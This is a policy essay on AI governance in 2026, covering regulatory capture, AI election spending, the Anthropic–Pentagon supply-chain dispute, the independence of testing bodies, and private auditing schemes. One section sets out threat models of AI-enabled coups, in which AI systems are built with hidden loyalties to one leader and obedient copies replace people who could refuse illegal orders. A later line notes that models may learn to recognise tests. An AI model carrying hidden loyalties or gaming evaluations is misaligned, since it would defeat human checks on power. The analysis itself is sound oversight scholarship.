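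Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to five AI companies and costs 260 million adults $5 each, or $1.3 billion in total. The country loses $300 million. But each company gains $200 million and can afford a large staff of lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting a rule that costs them $5.

But a rule that helps big companies isn't proof of capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator nobody has influenced may still approve products from established companies more readily, partly because it knows those companies better. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book he edited with David Moss, he asks anyone who alleges capture to establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted,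 and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep rivals out.

### What the AI industry's money bought

In the 2026 US elections, AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates) spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards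 and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Amodei had given Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money was not spent on elections.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of election records puts the total at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans either network backed also lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

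By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Money can't change the result in a safe seat, so most of it was wasted if the aim was to elect opponents of regulation. But it may earn the goodwill of someone who is certain to be in Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a further aim of punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. Counts of election wins and losses leave out any legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid Bores's fate.

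Donors can also make intent harder to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays more of Sledge's findings, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The charge against Amodei's plan

Besides a waiting period, the law Amodei outlined in November would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He argued the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

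Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add about 0.05% to the spending of a company with a $40 billion annual computing bill, which is roughly Anthropic's current rate, and 40% to the spending of a company that spends $50 million a year. But the burden depends on which companies the law covers. If it applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 do, the cost would be less than 4% of revenue for any company covered.

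Sacks had raised the question of coverage in October, when a bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He was probably right about the threshold, since a fixed one covers more models every year. Congress could raise it or add a revenue test. If Anthropic opposed a change that spared its small rivals without making anyone less safe, that would be real evidence for Sacks's charge.

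VandeHei and Allen reply that small models carry risks too, especially those that people can download and modify. This weakens the case for exempting small models, but the costs remain just as hard for a small company to pay.

Other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company designing rules for its own benefit would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits.

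Amodei still has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed Amodei wanted to limit, and was about to sell shares to the public. This objection holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because a company may honestly believe that whatever suits it is safe. By Carpenter's standard, however, the charge is premature, because Congress has passed nothing and policy has not changed. If self-interest were enough to dismiss an argument, Sacks's would fail too, since he is a venture capitalist and his industry would gain from lighter rules for start-ups.

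### Officials who want more power

Public choice economists expect officials to follow their own interests even when no company is lobbying them. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen modelled agency heads as trying to enlarge their budgets. The International Center for Law & Economics applies similar reasoning when it predicts that AI oversight will keep expanding.

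The events of June 2026 give this prediction some support. Within ten days of issuing an executive order that disclaimed licensing, the government issued another that took two models offline. But the prediction fails for CAISI, which has a tiny budget and no power to compel anyone. Officials' discretion over AI grew much faster than their expertise. Niskanen's theory would have predicted a large testing agency, but the White House and the Commerce Department gained influence without building one.

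### Who controls the testers

An agency's findings are useful to the public only if people believe nobody has edited them. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and an agency's tests catch 18 of them and correctly clear the other 80 models. The agency then declares 82 models safe, of which 2, or about 2%, are dangerous. Now suppose political appointees change half of the 18 warnings to "safe". The agency then declares 91 models safe, of which 11, or about 12%, are dangerous. A buyer who even suspects such editing has to trust every "safe" verdict less, including the ones nobody changed.

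In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, carried by ABC News, said critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as bioweapons, or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to President Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI's independence has brought it neither, and an accurate report doesn't help a president who ignores it, but a president can read the centre's work without supervising its staff.

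CAISI had already stopped publishing its reports. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd cited press reports that CAISI had been told to stop (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's security aims, asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". By August, other members of Congress were also asking about the lack of reports.

Secrecy is reasonable for some results, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But a state can withhold those details without halting publication completely. UK AISI published the success rates, the costs and its own setup error from the Zero Energy test without giving readers instructions for an attack.

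There is also evidence against the theory that the White House silenced CAISI to please American AI companies. According to Budd's letter, the centre had published reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American companies had good reason to welcome those reports, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A blanket halt looks more like general caution about security, or a wish to control public messaging, than a favour to the industry. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so outsiders can't tell what the motive was.

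### The state as customer and military rival

A government that buys AI for its armed forces wants powerful, available and obedient models. Those aims can conflict with safety. The US National Security Agency, for example, kept a flaw in Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying. After someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. According to Budd's letter, the same agency's director now decides when to share the government's classified assessments of AI models with developers and researchers.

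The clearest conflict over AI so far began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

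The government went further than ending its contract with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that the defence department invoked a rarely used law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

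The department relied on two statutes, which is why two courts heard the dispute.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
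| View of the government's evidence | "The record is slim" | "Ample support" for a security risk |

The law firm HSF Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court found enough support for the department's stated reason. Both could be right about the motive, because an official can have a valid reason and a vindictive one for the same decision. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a case about a dismissed teacher, the US Supreme Court handled mixed motives by asking whether the government would have made the same decision without the improper one. The Pentagon would quite likely have stopped using a product whose supplier rejected its terms, but it is much harder to believe that it would have tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

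The government's lawyers seem to have found the wider ban hard to defend. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that they told the California court contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department. This suggests that the ban was broader than the danger required, but also that a lawsuit can make officials back down.

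The government has a stronger case on who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a critical system will work. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On the government's view, these decisions belong to elected leaders rather than to Anthropic. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify damaging Anthropic's other business, because other suppliers will learn that they can lose far more than a contract by objecting.

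### Fewer people who can refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In August 1991, leaders of an attempted coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

Advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the officers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that nobody else detects, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 20 cooperate is

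0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Suppose an illegal order requires 20 people, each with an independent 90% chance of cooperating. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance that the remaining two people both cooperate is 0.9², or 81%. Training the AI to refuse illegal orders would help, but 18 copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so they provide one check instead of 18, and whoever trains the model controls it.

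This makes Anthropic's two restrictions more significant than they might seem, because governments have needed many willing people to carry out surveillance and use force. Current officials' lack of interest in those uses doesn't bind their successors. But a contract gives only weak protection, since the government can switch to a supplier with fewer scruples. A law banning mass surveillance would apply to every supplier.

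There is little evidence that any democratic government has used AI to escape the checks on its power. In June the US government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, but it gave up that control after a few days. It still depends on private companies' engineers and data centres, and those companies can sue. A centralised public project would remove that obstacle. Leaving all the power with the companies would not remove the danger, because a chief executive could also build a model loyal to one person.

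### Honest disagreement about ends

People with good motives can still want opposite policies. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks suggests that fears about AI are overblown: "I think this is becoming a panic." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Amodei thinks liability is necessary but not enough. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would have good reason to agree with Sacks, but someone who put it at one in ten would not. Better evidence could bring those estimates closer together.

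Evidence can't settle how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. Evaluators may be able to say that a model would probably speed up medical research and slightly raise the risk of an epidemic, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. Building the model doesn't give a company that authority either. An elected legislature has the best claim to decide, because it can bind everyone and voters can replace it, although people in other countries would bear some of the risk without a vote.

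Even a perfectly honest legislature may have no single set of ends. Suppose its members fall into three equal groups with these priorities:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Safety | A lead over China | Privacy |
| Group B | A lead over China | Privacy | Safety |
| Group C | Privacy | Safety | A lead over China |

If two groups out of three prefer safety to a lead over China, two prefer a lead over China to privacy, and two prefer privacy to safety, every option loses to another. When the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the person who sets the order of the votes can choose the result without changing anyone's mind. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It doesn't arise with every set of preferences, but when it does, a policy that many people dislike doesn't prove that somebody corrupted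 the process.

### Telling bad motives from weak capacity

Officials seldom admit to bad motives, and an overworked agency can do the same things as a corrupt one. Some patterns help to tell the two apart.

| Question | Suggests weak capacity | Suggests a bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government treat similar companies alike? | Mistakes hit friends and critics equally | Critics fare worse in the same situation |
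| Does it publish its reasons? | It gives reasons, though perhaps poor ones | It gives none, or changes them when someone objects |
| Does the remedy fit the stated danger? | It is clumsy, and officials soon correct it | It goes much further than the danger requires |
| What happens when the agency gets better staff? | Its decisions improve | Its decisions stay the same |

Repeated decisions give the best evidence of whether an agency is biased against a company. If its honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that eight out of eight would hurt it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. With only three mistakes, the chance is 12.5%, so three harmful mistakes are weak evidence of bias. The US government has made few formal decisions about individual frontier developers, so counting them can't yet show whether it is biased. An agency that treats Anthropic more harshly than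 a rival may also be responding to a relevant difference between the companies, such as Anthropic having a more capable model.

The wider Pentagon ban looks more like a failure of motive than the halt to CAISI's reports does. The ban followed a public disagreement and went well beyond the stated danger. The halt covered reports that helped American companies as well as any that might have embarrassed them, and security at least partly explains it. The June order against Anthropic's models is harder to classify, because officials gave the company few reasons but also had very little time and very few testing staff.

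### Agencies, publication, courts and legislatures

An independent agency can protect experts from a president by giving its head a fixed term and its staff a legal duty to report what they find. CAISI has no such protection, as the removal of its director in April showed. Separating a regulator from the officials who buy or promote a technology can help too. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in two in 1974. But an agency beyond the president's reach may start to favour the industry instead, particularly if its staff come from AI companies and expect to return to them.

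Publishing decisions takes the least effort of any safeguard and makes the others work better. Courts, journalists and rival companies can't spot unequal treatment if they don't know what the government decided or why, and a judge has very little to review when the terms of a voluntary scheme are secret. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass judicial accountability. Officials could publish the verdict and the reasons immediately and withhold sensitive details for some months.

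Courts can force the government to produce its evidence, as the California court did. Its final ruling came six months after the first announcement, long enough for the length of tasks that AI models can complete to about triple at METR's estimated rate. The temporary order came within four weeks, so judges can act quickly when they are willing to, but they are less willing in matters of defence. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to MeriTalk. Courts can also act only when someone sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to.

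Legislatures can do what the other safeguards can't, such as deciding which military uses of AI are acceptable and giving an agency's head a fixed term, but only if they act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political intransigence in Washington in September, and Congress had still passed no new AI law eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for one. Its members also have to raise money for their campaigns, which gives the industry a way to influence them. For CAISI, at least, a small measure would be enough. Budd could only ask for the reports by letter, but Congress could make publishing them a condition of the centre's next budget.

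## Arrangements that ask less of the state

If officials know too little about AI and may want the wrong things, one remedy is to leave them fewer decisions. Radical optionality would strengthen the state before it has to act. Other proposals would give part of the job to private regulators, auditors, insurers, a network of agencies or the public. Each reduces what the state needs to know, but somebody still has to check whether the people doing the work are doing it well.

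### Private regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. A company or nonprofit would get a licence by showing that its methods could keep cars within that limit. Every carmaker would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and later switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any whose standards fell.

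The government would mainly have to count accidents and would no longer need to know how to make a car safe. One regulator might use machine learning to spot risky driving in its clients' data, while another might write ordinary rules. China's technical standard for generative AI shows how much detail a state otherwise has to supply. It requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

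Hadfield and Clark want governments to keep setting the goals of regulation because many of the choices are political, such as what counts as a biased hiring program. They object to leaving these choices to industry standards bodies, whose rules the public often can't read. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them. Clark has an interest in their proposal because he co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire one of the private regulators they propose.

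A private regulator could also work in several countries. One regulator might check the data used to train a facial recognition system, while another might test the finished product. Each country would license only the regulators whose methods it trusted. A company could then sell in several countries through one regulator, even if those countries' governments had never agreed on common rules.

But the market needs enough clients. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three AI companies could not support competing regulators. The United States has only five to ten developers at the frontier. If eight developers were divided equally among four regulators, a regulator would lose half its clients when one developer left. Hadfield and Clark also expect a government to find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. At the frontier there would be about as many regulators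 as developers, so the government would lose that advantage. The design seems better suited to the thousands of banks, employers and hospitals that use AI.

### Disasters too rare to count

Car accidents are common enough that officials would soon notice a regulator whose clients' cars crashed twice as often as others, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose a good regulator's clients together have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). Officials who looked only at outcomes could barely tell the two apart until a catastrophe happened.

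Hadfield and Clark work through one such case, the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack their models. An expert group would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. The group would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as methods improved.

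This procedure is sensible, but the experts would have no outcomes to assess, so they would have to judge methods instead. To do that, they would need much of the knowledge that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts, though perhaps fewer.

### A regulator paid by the companies it supervises

Suppose a private regulator has five clients that each pay it $10 million a year. One of them threatens to move to a rival unless the regulator drops a difficult test. Without the test, the client has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident each year. The regulator's licence is worth $200 million in future profits, and the government will certainly revoke it after an incident. Giving way therefore costs the regulator an expected

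0.02 × $200 million = $4 million a year,

while refusing costs it $10 million a year in fees. It drops the test.

The government can change this by finding the weakened test before anything goes wrong. If officials re-examine one client in ten each year and recognise a weak test 60% of the time, the regulator has a 6% chance of losing its licence this way. That adds $12 million to the expected cost of giving way, so refusing becomes the better choice. If less skilled officials recognise a weak test only 20% of the time, they add just $4 million, bringing the total to $8 million, and the regulator still gives way. In this example the state can leave nine tenths of the testing to others, but its own testers must be skilled enough to recognise when private testers have weakened a test.

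Credit rating agencies before 2008 had a similar conflict of interest. Banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could take their business elsewhere. Many investors relied on a top rating because they could not examine thousands of mortgages themselves. The commission that investigated the financial crisis for Congress found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

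Hadfield and Clark treat credit rating agencies as a warning. They say that the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings and that the government did not formally oversee them. In 2006 Congress did authorize the Securities and Exchange Commission to inspect the agencies, but it barred the commission from regulating how they arrived at their ratings.

The agencies had conflicts of interest, but they also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and competition between them did not correct the mistake. Private AI regulators could share a mistake too, for instance by all using tests that models had learned to recognise. Unlike the agencies, they could lose their licences, but the other case Hadfield and Clark warn about shows that formal powers are not enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authority over Boeing but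 let the company certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX. Before two of the aircraft crashed, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate.

*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, also raises the possibility that AI companies will buy the start-ups that regulate them. A licence could forbid this. In the model, the government is strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator, but regulatory markets are meant for weak governments, which may not be able to do this.

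### Protection from lawsuits in return for audits

Dean Ball, who also helped write the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, would make private regulation voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each of which writes its own safety standards. A developer that joins one must pass a yearly audit. In return, nobody can sue it for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The protection does not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Hugging Face could therefore probably still have sued OpenAI over the attack in July 2026.

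Ball compares AI with the telephone network, pointing out that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He thinks lawsuits would leave judges and juries with no expertise to set the first safety standards, and notes that only about half the money paid in such cases reaches victims. He is also wary of a single public regulator, because every profession that AI threatens would lobby it. Lawyers, for example, might ask for a rule requiring a lawyer to review any legal work an AI does.

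The commission would have to recognise bad technical standards, though it would not have to write its own. If a private body were negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the body's clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body, since another client's disaster could leave them open to lawsuits. But the effect on other clients would also make officials less likely to revoke a licence. If one body covered four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would punish three of them for the fourth one's failure.

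The bargain also removes some of the pressure that liability puts on developers. Under Ball's plan, a hospital that criminals attacked with a certified model's help would have no claim against the developer, and the criminals would probably never pay. As with a menu of testing and penalties, the developers that expect the most lawsuits have the most to gain by joining. That is useful if the audits are strict, but lax audits would give the worst companies immunity. Ball suggests milder versions, in which the protection stops at, say, $500 million of property damage, or courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise. The second version seems safer, because a victim who found that the audit was a sham could still win.

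### Auditors that companies can't choose

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to address the conflict of interest. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each company, so a developer could no longer threaten to switch to a more lenient auditor. The state would need far fewer testers of its own, but it would have to set the accreditation standard and notice when an auditor fell below it.

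UK AISI and CAISI also test AI models, so the proposal overstates the problem when it describes safety claims as now relying entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their emissions.

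The same reform might achieve less in AI, because a judgement about whether a model would help a terrorist is harder to repeat than a measurement at a chimney. The clearinghouse also has two weaknesses that the experiment did not. A developer that expected a bad result could choose not to opt in. The second weakness is political. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president, but the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted lenient audits could pressure the officials who assign the auditors.

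### Insurers as inspectors

Under an insurance scheme, insurers would price the risk, and they would lose money if they got it wrong. The state would have to make developers buy cover, check that insurers could pay, and run courts to settle claims, but it would not have to estimate the danger of each model.

The insurer would have to estimate the risk instead of the state. Trout found that commercial insurers will cover one company for up to roughly $20 billion. If the yearly chance of a loss that large is 0.01%, the fair premium is $2 million, and if it is 1%, the fair premium is $200 million. An insurer that can't tell these cases apart will charge close to the higher figure or refuse to sell. Officials then couldn't conclude from a high premium that the developer was careless, because the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty.

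Insurers could refuse to cover AI developers. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the United States in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft makers, day-care providers and town governments unable to afford insurance or, in some cases, to get it at all. If the law required AI developers to hold insurance, a similar refusal would amount to a ban that no official had chosen.

Insurance should work better where claims are frequent. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* describes a malpractice insurer that sets doctors' premiums by whether they follow their profession's norms for using AI. Such an insurer can learn from thousands of claims. A market in AI insurance already exists, since Trout works in it, but its prices are a poor guide to dangers that have not yet produced a claim.

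### What governments have adopted

American states began to pass laws on independent verification in 2026. Illinois went furthest and, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), was the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows in a second phase (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

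California chose a voluntary scheme. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The final law lets each organisation propose its own methods, and the agency judges whether they are good enough. In an earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have set the safety standards. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

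Other measures are at an earlier stage. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot. In Congress, a draft of the Great American AI Act would have CAISI license the verifiers (*Fathom's Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

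| Measure | Must developers take part? | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Yes, if they are large | Law signed in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No | Law signed in September 2026; designation rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Law signed in September 2026; register due by January 2029 |
| Virginia | No | Study ordered in April 2026 |
| Connecticut | No | Pilot passed by the legislature in 2026 |
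| Great American AI Act | Yes, if they are large | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

None of these laws sets up a full regulatory market or grants the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed. In California, an audit will be relevant evidence in a lawsuit but will not settle it. The clearinghouse is still a proposal. The audits in Illinois and the designations in California had not begun by December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether they work.

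SB 813 lets a company pay its assessor at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but a company that dislikes its report can still hire a different assessor the next year. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, opposed both Californian bills mainly because they could add to a patchwork of conflicting standards. OpenAI supported both, but its support may be little evidence of their strength, since SB 813 does not require OpenAI to do anything.

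### Several public bodies instead of one

Governments can also divide the work among themselves. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for a loose network of governments, expert groups and standards bodies rather than a single world regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. No member would need to understand everything, and if one failed, others could carry on. They also see the overlap between members as a set of natural experiments that show which approaches work.

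Kerry and colleagues take as their precedent the internet, which has no central government. ICANN, a nonprofit, manages the internet's names and numbers and now answers to "the stakeholders of the internet" instead of to the United States. They acknowledge that the internet also spread harmful information and later needed security and privacy fixes. A more basic difference is that an AI developer can gain by skipping a safety test, whereas few people gain by breaking ICANN's rules, because everyone who runs a network wants its addresses to work with everyone else's.

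A network is much better at noticing a danger than at stopping it. Suppose four agencies each have an independent 50% chance of recognising that a model is dangerous. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

But if all four must agree to block the model, the chance of a block is only 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Letting any one agency block it avoids that problem but would block more harmless models. If each agency has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, at least one will object about 34% of the time.

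The Cosmos Institute would give many decisions about AI to professional bodies, arguing that oncologists, for example, learn how AI performs in cancer medicine by using it. It draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and water for centuries. In Valencia, farmers' associations manage their own canals, and a tribunal settles disputes between them. Self-governance of this kind is a good model for decisions about how AI is used, although a profession may call a tool unsafe to protect its members' jobs. The Cosmos Institute still thinks states must coordinate to protect the weights of frontier models and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

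### Asking the public

The public can contribute knowledge that no expert has about what people want and what risks they will accept. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worries that societies give up participation for safety, describes how this worked in Taiwan. Campaigners used Pol.is, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements, to find proposals with broad agreement, and these became a basis for legislation.

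In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic tried the method on AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written. Anthropic then trained one model on each set of rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics.

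The participants did not have to judge whether the model could break into a hospital's network, and a vote would have been a poor way to find out. Anthropic also chose the question and was free to ignore the answer. A government that held such an exercise would still need experts to describe the risks and officials to carry out the result. It would also have reason to choose participants by lottery, because the people who volunteer for these events, as the Cosmos Institute points out, are usually activists, academics and participation professionals.

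### When one careless developer is enough

Critics of decentralised control argue that it fails against the worst dangers. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some future technology might let a few people devastate civilisation, and only much stronger policing and global governance could reliably prevent it. If one release can cause a catastrophe, decentralised control can fail even when most developers choose strict regulators.

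Competition between regulators can make this worse. Suppose each of five private regulators wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models. If a developer can apply to each in turn until one says yes, and their mistakes are independent, it will get approval about

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

of the time. A single regulator with the same error rate would approve only 5%. Governments could close most of this gap by making regulators share their refusals, so that a developer could not hide an earlier one. They would have less success with a developer that never applied, which is free to stay out of any voluntary scheme and may be beyond the reach of a compulsory one if it is abroad.

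Dispersed bodies may also lack the power to stop anyone. Under the Great American AI Act, a verifier that found an imminent threat would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. This protects developers from a mistaken or malicious verifier, but it is slower than an order like Lutnick's.

The critics are right that somebody must be able to say no and enforce it. But their argument supports central control over a few decisions, such as whether to halt a dangerous release, more than central control over testing and standards. A single tester could just as easily have made the rating agencies' mistake about house prices, with no rival to point it out. A government could let several independent bodies report dangers and give one regulator the power to order a short halt while it investigates. The regulator would need enough expertise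 to tell a real danger from a false alarm within days, and a court would need the power to overrule it if it used a halt to punish a critic.
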